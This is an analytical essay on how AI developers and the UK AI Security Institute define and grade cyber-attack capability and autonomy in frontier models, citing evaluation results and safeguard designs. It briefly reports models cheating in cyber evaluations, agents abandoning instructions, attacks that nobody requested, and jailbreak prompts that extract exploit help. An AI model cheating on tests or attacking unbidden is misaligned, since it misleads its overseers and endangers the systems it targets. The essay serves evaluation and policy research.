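Google dropped the word "autonomy", but its broad uplift level can still include automation as an extreme case, because an attacker with a fully independent agent has received about as much uplift as anyone could. A report that a model had reached uplift level 1 therefore wouldn't show whether it had assisted human hackers or done their work itself. An agent that starts an intrusion nobody wanted gives no attacker uplift, so Google's framework deals with that behaviour separately, under models that evade oversight.

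### Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon

The other four developers' 2025 frameworks mostly start from uplift and treat automation as part of what the attacker gains. The companies revise these frameworks often, so the 2025 versions show how they drafted thresholds at the time but are not a reliable guide to their current rules.

Meta described catastrophic scenarios, then asked how much the model contributed to each. One scenario was an automated, end-to-end break-in at a large company that followed good security practice, such as keeping every machine fully patched and requiring more than a password to log in. A model was rated High if it gave significant uplift towards such a scenario without making it possible, and Critical if it uniquely made it possible. The attack in the scenario was automated, but the level measured the model's contribution, so a model that never touched a network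 could in principle have reached High by helping people build the attacking system.

The word "uniquely" makes Meta's Critical threshold depend on what else is available. If a rival's free model could do the same, Meta's model would not be unique, although it would be equally dangerous. Every uplift threshold needs a baseline of this kind. Google's is a world without generative AI, which stays fixed as the technology improves. OpenAI also limits its framework to outcomes that people couldn't achieve with the tools of about 2021, which is one of five criteria it drew partly from Meta. A baseline that includes rival models rises as they improve, so a more capable model can provide less uplift than its predecessor did.

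Amazon's threshold was material uplift to a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations. The uplift had to be enough for this person to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and to automate the development and use of exploits for them. The person does the automating, with the model's help. Amazon was unusually specific about the attacker's skill level, which gives testers some idea of whom to recruit for a trial.

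Microsoft's upper levels likewise described meaningful uplift to attackers of low to medium skill, and judged the danger by how disruptive the resulting attacks would be. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold in its 2025 versions. It listed cyber operations as an area to investigate, specifically whether a model could significantly "enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks. Because of the "or", a positive finding would not show how autonomous the model was, since a model that gave attackers expert advice and one that carried out attacks unsupervised would both qualify.

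### Terms that the frameworks leave undefined

OpenAI uses "hardened" in both of its levels without defining it. Security specialists generally call a system hardened when its owner has removed unneeded software, installed updates and restricted access. The word can describe a product or an organisation, which are very different targets. OpenAI's September post reports tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, which fits the exploit condition. The freight company might run both products and still have an old server with an easily guessed password. Or its machines might be well secured but unmonitored at night. In either case, graders could disagree about whether the company is "reasonably hardened", whereas Meta's examples (patches and a second login step) would let two graders reach the same answer.

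The threshold doesn't specify where an "end-to-end" operation starts or finishes. The freight job could start with the tester's list of reachable systems or with the choice of a company to attack, and it could finish when the first file is stolen or when someone sells the data. OpenAI's definition of Long-range Autonomy mentions tricking people "when needed", which suggests a broad idea of what an operation involves, but that definition belongs to a different category. If a model needs a person only to phone the company's help desk and talk someone out of a password, graders could differ on whether to credit it with nearly the whole operation or judge that it failed to work end-to-end.

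"Human intervention" could refer to any of several small acts:

- approving an action that the model has proposed
- restarting a run after the computer crashes
- picking the one exploit that works out of fifty that the model has written

A person who approves a model's actions adds little to its ability, and one who restarts a computer adds nothing. A person who picks the working exploit from fifty candidates may add a great deal if the choice takes expertise, but hardly anything if a program can test all fifty, as XBOW's validators do for suspected flaws. If a definition of autonomy allowed no human action at all, it would exclude models for trivial reasons, such as needing someone to restart a computer. A definition that disallowed only expert judgement would need a way to identify it.

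People also help a model in advance by building its harness, and developers clearly mean to count these tools in its favour. OpenAI writes of a "tool-augmented model" and tests with the best harnesses available. Google likewise aims to test the systems that people will probably build with the model. OpenAI goes further and applies its framework to agentic systems as well as models, so a new harness can require a new assessment even if the model is unchanged.

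But a harness can also contain an expert's plan for the attack. If "intervention" means only what people do during a run, a model that follows this plan could meet the exploit condition. It could not meet the attack condition, because it received much more than a goal. Most real harnesses fall between a bare set of tools and a complete plan, with advice such as "map the network before choosing a machine". OpenAI's conditions don't specify how much advice a model can receive before it has been given a strategy rather than only a goal.

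Google avoids several of these terms, but the terms it uses instead are no clearer. Its glossary defines "safety case" and "alert threshold" but not "uplift", "high impact" or "severe". The definition is also nearly circular, because uplift is sufficient when it produces enough harm, and only the undefined word "severe" indicates how much harm is enough.

### Why the wording stays loose

Developers defend the flexibility mainly by pointing out that the field is young. Google DeepMind writes that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing and that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". It expects its levels to change as research improves. OpenAI treats test scores as indications and bases the decision on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how trustworthy the tests are. It also regards any one test result as a lower bound, because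 someone may soon build a better harness.

OpenAI's scores on one kind of capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, according to Axios. A threshold of 60% set that summer would have looked ambitious, but the models would have passed it by November without showing whether they could attack a real company. The Frontier Model Forum says that setting such thresholds is difficult and that developers also have to consider defenders, who need many of the same abilities. A threshold defined to include every model that can find security flaws would also restrict the people who fix them.

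Flexibility in the safeguards is harder to justify by the state of the science. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, though it promises to announce the change and to remain more protective than that developer. Google may also consider whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. Two models at the same level can therefore receive different protection because of what competitors have done.

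Critics accept that thresholds are hard to define precisely, but object to the ones developers have written. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls High "pretty vague" and Critical "extremely high", which would leave a wide range of dangerous models in the High level, with nobody able to tell where that level begins. The same critic is fairly relaxed about the consequences, because if people can reach a model only through the developer's own service, small-scale misuse will probably come to light before anything large happens, and the developer can then withdraw the model. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model whose weights are public or stolen.

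The more serious objection is that developers decide what terms such as "hardened" mean and then apply them to their own products, which gives them a lot of discretion, even if they use it cautiously. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, describes the framework as an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice on safeguards, and a board committee oversees the process.

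SAE faced the same problem with cars and reduced it by publishing rulings on awkward cases, such as ordinary cruise control or a driver who neglects the road. Developers could do the same without setting a test score. They could state whether an approval counts as human intervention, whether a harness may contain a plan, and whether a company that patches its systems but doesn't monitor them is reasonably hardened. These answers would stay useful after the benchmarks went out of date and would reveal nothing that helps an attacker.

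## How developers decide that a model has crossed a cyber threshold

OpenAI's thresholds don't set passing scores, so people have to judge whether test results amount to High or Critical. The company's researchers and outside testers run the tests. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the results along with other evidence, and the company's top management decides. In 2026 this process produced three kinds of finding: a model might have reached a level, had reached it, or had fallen short.

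| Date (2026) | Model | OpenAI's finding | What the published evidence showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | Unassisted attacks on lightly defended simulated networks, and no reassurance about harder targets |
| 7 August | GPT-6 Astra | Critical not ruled out | Only the absence of reassurance |
| 1 September | GPT-6 Astra | Meets Critical | Almost unassisted discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws |
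| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | Strong assistance to OpenAI's own researchers, and high scores on exploit tests |

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the three canaries

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but chose High because it could no longer rule the level out.

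OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or stay hidden. It matched each skill with a test and set a "canary" threshold for each, a score that warns of possible danger. Earlier models had missed at least one of the three thresholds, which helped OpenAI rule out High. Passing all three was "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to be High, but OpenAI still treated a model that passed them as High.

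On the first test, a set of professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles, GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On the second, CVE-Bench, models attack web applications with real flaws, without seeing the source code. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to measure consistency, the skill it says GPT-5.2-Codex lacked. But OpenAI ran only 34 of the benchmark's challenges, so the gap between GPT-5.2-Codex, which was below High, and GPT-5.3-Codex, which was treated as High, amounts to about one challenge. OpenAI may have had other evidence that GPT-5.2-Codex was inconsistent.

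The difference was much larger in the third test, OpenAI's cyber range, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor passed eight. In one scenario, earlier models had succeeded only when people gave them technical details needed for the exploit, but GPT-5.3-Codex worked out the whole route by itself. This is good evidence that the model can operate without help, at least on a simulated network.

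However, a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so the 80% doesn't measure how reliably the model succeeded. The simulated networks also had less clutter than real ones and no security team to notice an intruder and respond. GPT-5.3-Codex failed three scenarios, including the one that required it to get past a detection system.

The security company Irregular ran its own tests, in which the model succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, 72% at finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% at evading defences. The model sometimes gave up or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions, and the testers then told it to continue. This gave it no expertise, but under a strict reading of "without human intervention" those runs would count as assisted.

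Irregular also tested the model on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage operation under realistic constraints, and the model solved none of the challenges. OpenAI still treated it as High. That is defensible, because a model can also reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws without completing a whole attack, and because a model that fails in one harness might succeed in a better one. But if a score of zero on the most realistic test could not rule out High, it is hard to see what could have, except failing one of OpenAI's three canaries.

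Because of the High label, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, tracked suspicious accounts, and required people who often did high-risk security work to verify their identity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors also sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber abilities.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below Critical

GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, did not reach the highest level, although it can do far more than advise a hacker. OpenAI reports that it completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step intrusion, in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

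OpenAI nevertheless treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical. In testing, the model found flaws and built pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. So finishing a long operation wasn't enough for Critical if the target was too easy. This is the clearest case of OpenAI citing a test result to rule out a level.

### Astra in August

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It cited several days of internal evaluations and expert opinions, but it published no scores and did not say whether the model had worked alone or with help.

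The finding affected OpenAI's work immediately because Critical requires safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. The precautionary finding is hard to dismiss as marketing because it slowed work on the company's most important product.

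By 18 August, OpenAI was citing "preliminary evidence" that Astra may meet the threshold. This is a slightly stronger claim than saying that the company cannot rule it out, which could be true only because its tests are poor.

### Astra in September

On 1 September, OpenAI dropped its earlier qualification and wrote that it believed Astra met the Critical cyber threshold. It published most of the evidence two days later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

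Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. OpenAI doubted this result because the model might have seen the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 more recently published flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

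These benchmarks measure skill more than independence, since they supply the flaw or at least point to the software that contains it. Longer runs on real products, including a browser and the kernel (core) of an operating system, are more relevant evidence. In these runs, Astra received a goal, the target's source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. OpenAI's experts were present only to keep the runs safe and check the results, and were not allowed to share knowledge or ideas or influence the direction of the research.

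In the browser run, Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the build they had given it lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system run, Astra went from the initial goal to full control of the machine within 12 hours.

Both runs come close to unassisted operation. The experts' second request in the browser run was a kind of intervention, but it corrected a mistake in the test and didn't suggest how to attack. The 1 September announcement mentions neither the weaker build nor the second request. It also describes the operating system attack as combining several flaws, while the system card describes it as using only one. This difference hardly affects the autonomy level, but it matters for judging how difficult the task was.

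Irregular's results are more mixed. In a test on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into hardened software, while Irregular saw it fail against every fully hardened target. The most likely explanation is that Irregular's "fully hardened" is a stricter standard than OpenAI's "hardened". Someone who applied Irregular's standard to OpenAI's definition could reasonably have rated Astra High.

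The published evidence is weaker for the other route to Critical, in which a model devises and carries out a novel attack from only a general goal. Astra solved nine of ten CyScenarioBench challenges at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none seven months earlier. But the scenarios were sandboxed, and solving one doesn't require a novel strategy. Astra also scored only 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges. The evidence supports a claim that Astra can find and exploit serious flaws with almost no human help, which is enough for Critical, but it doesn't establish that Astra could steal from a well-defended company and evade its security team.

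OpenAI based its safeguards on two dangers: people misusing Astra, and Astra attacking something without being asked. It encrypted saved copies of the model and required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it internally. It also held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August. The Safety Advisory Group then advised on whether the safeguards were sufficient for release, and management decided they were.

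### Designations since Astra

Later in September, OpenAI treated two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, to a few approved customers and rated it Critical. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been High.

Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol managed only 166 with the same test system.

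These figures are evidence that the model strongly assisted researchers, but they don't show how many of the 948 exploits it produced without a person choosing where it should look or correcting its mistakes.

On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's score as 42.4%. If the test conditions were similar, the boundary between High and Critical falls between 32% and 42% on this benchmark, although OpenAI has never said that it sets the boundary there.

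### What a precautionary level means

The case for precaution is that tests can miss abilities. A model may do badly because the harness is poor, the run is too short, or it refuses a task it could complete. If OpenAI waited for proof, it might release a dangerous model without safeguards, whereas a false alarm mainly inconveniences legitimate users. It follows the same policy for biological risks, treating models as High while further laboratory studies are pending.

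This is a sensible policy on safeguards, but it changes what a published level means. OpenAI defines a High model as one that removes bottlenecks to attacks. It labeled GPT-5.3-Codex High because it couldn't rule out that the model met this definition, so the label doesn't establish that the model can remove those bottlenecks.

Even people close to the decision blur the difference between treating a model as High as a precaution and finding that it meets the threshold. A precaution can then come to be described as a finding without any new evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that on the day of the release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'", while the company's blog post said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. In its August statement about Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had "assessed" GPT-5.6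 Sol at the High threshold, although the model's system card refers only to "treating" it as High.

The precautionary label also groups together models with very different abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the CyScenarioBench challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved six of ten, yet OpenAI treated both as High. The label also makes it hard to chart when models reached each level. OpenAI could no longer rule out High in February 2026, but the ability itself may have arrived later, or earlier if the tests had missed it.

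OpenAI could avoid most of this confusion by publishing its degree of confidence next to the level, such as "High, not ruled out" or "Critical, demonstrated". It already has this information and usually includes it in its system cards, but more people see the word "High" than the sentence that qualifies it.

### How other developers reach a decision

Google DeepMind comes closer to separating a warning from a finding. Its alert thresholds are test scores that indicate a model may be approaching a level and needs closer study. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its cyber uplift level but not the level itself. GPT-5.3-Codex was in a similar position when it passed OpenAI's canaries, but OpenAI gave it the level's label. Two companies with nearly the same evidence could therefore publish results that sound opposite.

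Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal cyber level, so an assessment under it could describe what a model did without judging whether the model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models are therefore hard to compare with OpenAI's by label. For example, Claude Mythos's operating-system and browser exploits come close to what OpenAI's exploit condition describes. OpenAI could call Astra "the first model" at Critical partly because the level exists only in OpenAI's framework.

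Amazon assessed Nova Premier in 2025 using automated benchmarks, attacks by experts and uplift studies, and concluded that the model was safe to release. Models have improved so much since then that the assessment is now mainly of historical interest. The mix of methods suited Amazon's threshold, which concerns how much a model helps a moderately skilled attacker. Automated tests can show what an agent does alone, but measuring how much it helps a person requires human participants. OpenAI's expert-led runs on Astra were meant to show what the model could do alone, so the experts had to withhold their own ideas. A model could therefore do well in one kind of study and badly in the other.

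### The model and the released product

A designation describes what a model can do, but the version that customers receive may refuse to do it. OpenAI measured this difference by testing Astra on security tasks, first with its normal safeguards and then with Daybreak Blue, an access tier for verified defenders.

| Task | Astra with normal safeguards | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
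| Simulated attacks for a security test | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

Both columns show the same model. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests, because the tier permits defensive work but still blocks much other work. Daybreak Red, the next tier, gives approved customers access to the specialised models. OpenAI built GPT-5.6 Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol partly by training it to refuse less, so a "cyber" model differs from a general model partly in what it is permitted to do.

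Infobae reports that in another test, which used attacks against known flaws in business software, Astra refused every task with its defensive filters on, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%. Both models are designated Critical. A grader who knew only Astra's designation would have expected it to complete the attacks, but one who tested only the released version would have concluded that it was useless to an attacker.

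The released product can also have less autonomy than the model is capable of. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that if Astra's safeguards flag an action, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review it, while a task running through OpenAI's API stops. OpenAI has in effect added a human decision to an agent that can work without one. On a scale based on the human's role, such as that of Feng and colleagues, the product would get a lower autonomy level than the same model without the safeguards. However, the safeguards run alongside the agent, and OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action can happen before they intervene.

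All of this depends on the safeguards working. Without the other layers of protection, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into giving harmful cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own testers found new ways to get help with exploits, and the company then tried to block them. Four outside firms found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. Attackers can also divide the work among several accounts or take over a trusted customer's account, and the safeguards would not restrain a thief who copied the model's weights. Developers therefore have good reason to base a designation on the model without its safeguards.

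With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI limits which systems the model attacks more than how much of an attack it performs. OpenAI tested the limit on systems by placing easily hacked services outside the authorised target. Without the safety instructions that OpenAI adds in the released product, GPT-6 Cyber left those services alone in 99.93% of cases and GPT-5.6 Cyber in 94.49%, according to Infobae. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left them alone in every case.

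## How government reports grade AI hacking

Governments test some of the same models as developers do, but their published results have no equivalent of High or Critical. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often gets access to models before release, reports how skilled a person would have to be to solve the tasks a model solves, how long those tasks would take an expert, and how far the model gets through a simulated attack on a network. The model works without help in each case, so the results are evidence of what it can do alone and must be interpreted carefully when applied to operations that involve people.

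### Tasks graded by human skill

AISI began testing cyber abilities in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window, then moved on to small practical tasks in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the four grades, which are based on the experience a person would typically need to complete a task.

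| Grade | Who could typically solve the task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

The counts are for a selection of 70 tasks that AISI uses to compare new models with old ones. The full set has 96.

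Before April 2025 no model could complete an expert task. A year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The basic tasks no longer separate the leading models, which had all fully solved them by February 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The 70-task selection has so few expert tasks that solving one more raises a model's success rate on them by 12.5 percentage points.

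These grades describe how difficult a task is and have very little to do with how closely a person supervises the model. Suppose the freight company's login page has a flaw that only someone with ten years' experience could normally exploit. The task is "expert" whether an agent does it alone overnight or a tester types every command with advice from a chat model. AISI's models did work alone, but a reader couldn't tell that from the phrase "expert level". The grade also doesn't mean that the model has an expert's general judgement. AISI points out that even its hardest tasks test single skills, while a real attack can take dozens of steps on several machines.

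### Task length at 80% reliability

AISI's second measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. METR uses the same measure for software work, but with a 50% success rate. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

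The 16-minute figure for Sonnet 4.5 is the time an expert takes on the task, not how long the model can hack before it needs a person. The model might take two minutes or an hour on the same task. It can also complete longer tasks, but less often, which may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry.

AISI calls this a measure of autonomy, which is fair in that nobody helps the model and longer tasks usually take more sustained work. But, as with Ee and colleagues' use of task length, the number also rises when a fully independent model becomes more skilled. AISI also acknowledges that human time is only a rough guide to difficulty for a machine, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

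In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. With any one model left out, the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

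Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also came close to the limit of what AISI's tasks can measure. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and also solved the sixth when AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Without that limit, the success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for these models. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that the results understate what the models can do. It later reported that raising such limits changes both how capable the agents appear and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

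Articles that repeat the figure tend to leave out these conditions. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* describes a letter that UK ministers sent to businesses on 15 April 2026, along with AISI data that it summarises as AI cyber capabilities "doubling roughly every four months". AISI measured the length of self-contained tasks with nobody defending the target, and it warns that it doesn't know how the results would carry over to defended systems. A company director who read only the article could think that attackers become twice as dangerous every four months.

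### The Last Ones

AISI's third measure, the cyber range, comes closer to a real intrusion. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute began building its own ranges because capture-the-flag puzzles were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing defenders' monitoring.

The best known of these ranges is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack consists of 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for it. The conditions matter as much as the number of steps:

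- The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login credentials.
- The range's builders put vulnerabilities into the network and arranged them into a chain. There is no security team and no defensive software, and the agent loses nothing by setting off an alert.
- Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.
- People tell the model to attack and give it access. AISI describes the attack itself as autonomous.

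| Model | Reported | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during its development. OpenAI's own count for GPT-5.5 was one lower, perhaps because it came from a different set of runs.

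The two Mythos results show why a grade should specify the model's version as well as its name. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six successes could easily be chance. But the newer checkpoint was probably better, because it also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the older one had never completed it.

The average number of steps is harder to interpret than the number of complete attacks. Mythos Preview's three complete attacks in April account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it took in ten attempts, so the other seven attempts ended after about 18 steps on average. An attacker would want to know how much help the model would have needed to continue from there. In its comparison of open and closed models, AISI acknowledges that it cannot tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could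 not keep up a long plan. A model that lacked the skill would need an expert, while one that lost track of its plan might need only somebody to remind it what it was doing. A count of steps can't separate these cases, but Feng and colleagues' method of adding human help until an agent succeeds could.

Steps also differ in size and kind. Cooling Tower is a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) gives its length as seven steps, yet models completed it later than the other range. When Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April, it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was not evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

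A complete attack on "The Last Ones" is good evidence of independence, within limits that AISI states fairly precisely. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. Like one of SAE's usage specifications, this conclusion includes the conditions under which it holds. In the freight job, the agent would begin with the tester's laptop already plugged in at the office. It could then take over the records server and everything else without her help, but it would not have shown that it could get into the network from outside the office or do any of this with a security team watching.

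### A harder range with no planned route

By December AISI had a much better-defended range, called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do so.

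| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route | A planted chain of 32 steps | None planted |
| Starting access | On the network, without credentials | The same, but closer to the internal systems than AISI intended |
| Defences | No defenders or defensive tools | Hardened systems and automated protection on each machine, but no people responding |
| Goal | Control of the whole network | Administrative control of the research systems |
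| Human help during the attack | None | None |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure problem cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had completed "The Last Ones", an easier range, in most of OpenAI's attempts. If a grader gave Sol a level for unassisted intrusion based on the easier range, its results on the harder one would not support that level.

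Zero Energy has no planted route, unlike "The Last Ones", where an agent has to find a path that the designers know exists. The agents in Zero Energy received only the objective, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, and AISI had seen nothing like it on its earlier ranges. This is much stronger evidence than success in "The Last Ones" that the models choose and adapt their steps, which is how most sources distinguish autonomy from automation. AISI also thought the findings supported OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

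But without a planted route, AISI has no list of steps to measure partial progress against. Sol's score of zero could mean that it got nowhere or that it nearly succeeded.

The "five hours" in the headlines is the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra's was 42.6 hours, at a cost of $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives only the fastest time, as though it were typical. The difference matters to defenders because a security team that would miss an intruder overnight might well notice one who was still there during the working day.

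There was no such team in the test. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, one of the standard Windows protections. The network had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that companies accumulate. Some of these differences made the attack easier, but a lack of old equipment usually makes a network harder to attack. The UK's cyber agency noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

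The most important qualification is that an error in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as a position of "assumed compromise". The results therefore can't show that either model would have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting positions, outside and inside the network, which would let it grade the break-in separately.

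AISI treats the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve it. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. From this result, a government could infer that a criminal group with the Astra models no longer needs experts for this part of an attack, but not how much more a group that has experts could do with the models.

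In July AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason not to rely on the scores alone. On a range with a planted chain, AISI can compare what the agent did with what the designers expected. Cheating is harder to define in Zero Energy, where any route is allowed. For instance, the models exploited the router error and AISI still counted the runs as solved, which seems right, since real networks have misconfigured routers too. The score also reflects only what a model does when told to attack, so AISI's findings on attacks that nobody requested do not affect it.

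### American tests and the distance between models

In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with AISI to assess Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI. According to AISI's summary, Kimi K3 trails the leading closed American models on cyber capability. This ranks the model relative to others without assigning it a level.

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on the ExploitBench browser test, ahead of the best earlier open model at 24%. GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% on the same test. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models achieved it in about 20 on average. On "The Last Ones", the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack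 once.

A ranking by exploits would therefore put Kimi K3 well below the leaders, because it had no complete success, but a scale based on finishing an operation unassisted would count the one it finished. OpenAI's Critical level also separates building exploits from carrying out attacks, and Kimi K3 shows that a model can finish an easy operation without being much good at building exploits. The comparison isn't quite even, because the testers switched off the closed models' safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

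AISI also measures, in months, how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, lag behind closed ones. On the small tasks, GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested by mid-2026, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the ranges, it performed about as well as one released nearly seven months earlier. For open models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The lag helps defenders plan because it suggests how long they have before attackers can run a given ability on their own computers. It isn't an autonomy grade, because it would stay the same if every model became more independent by the same amount.

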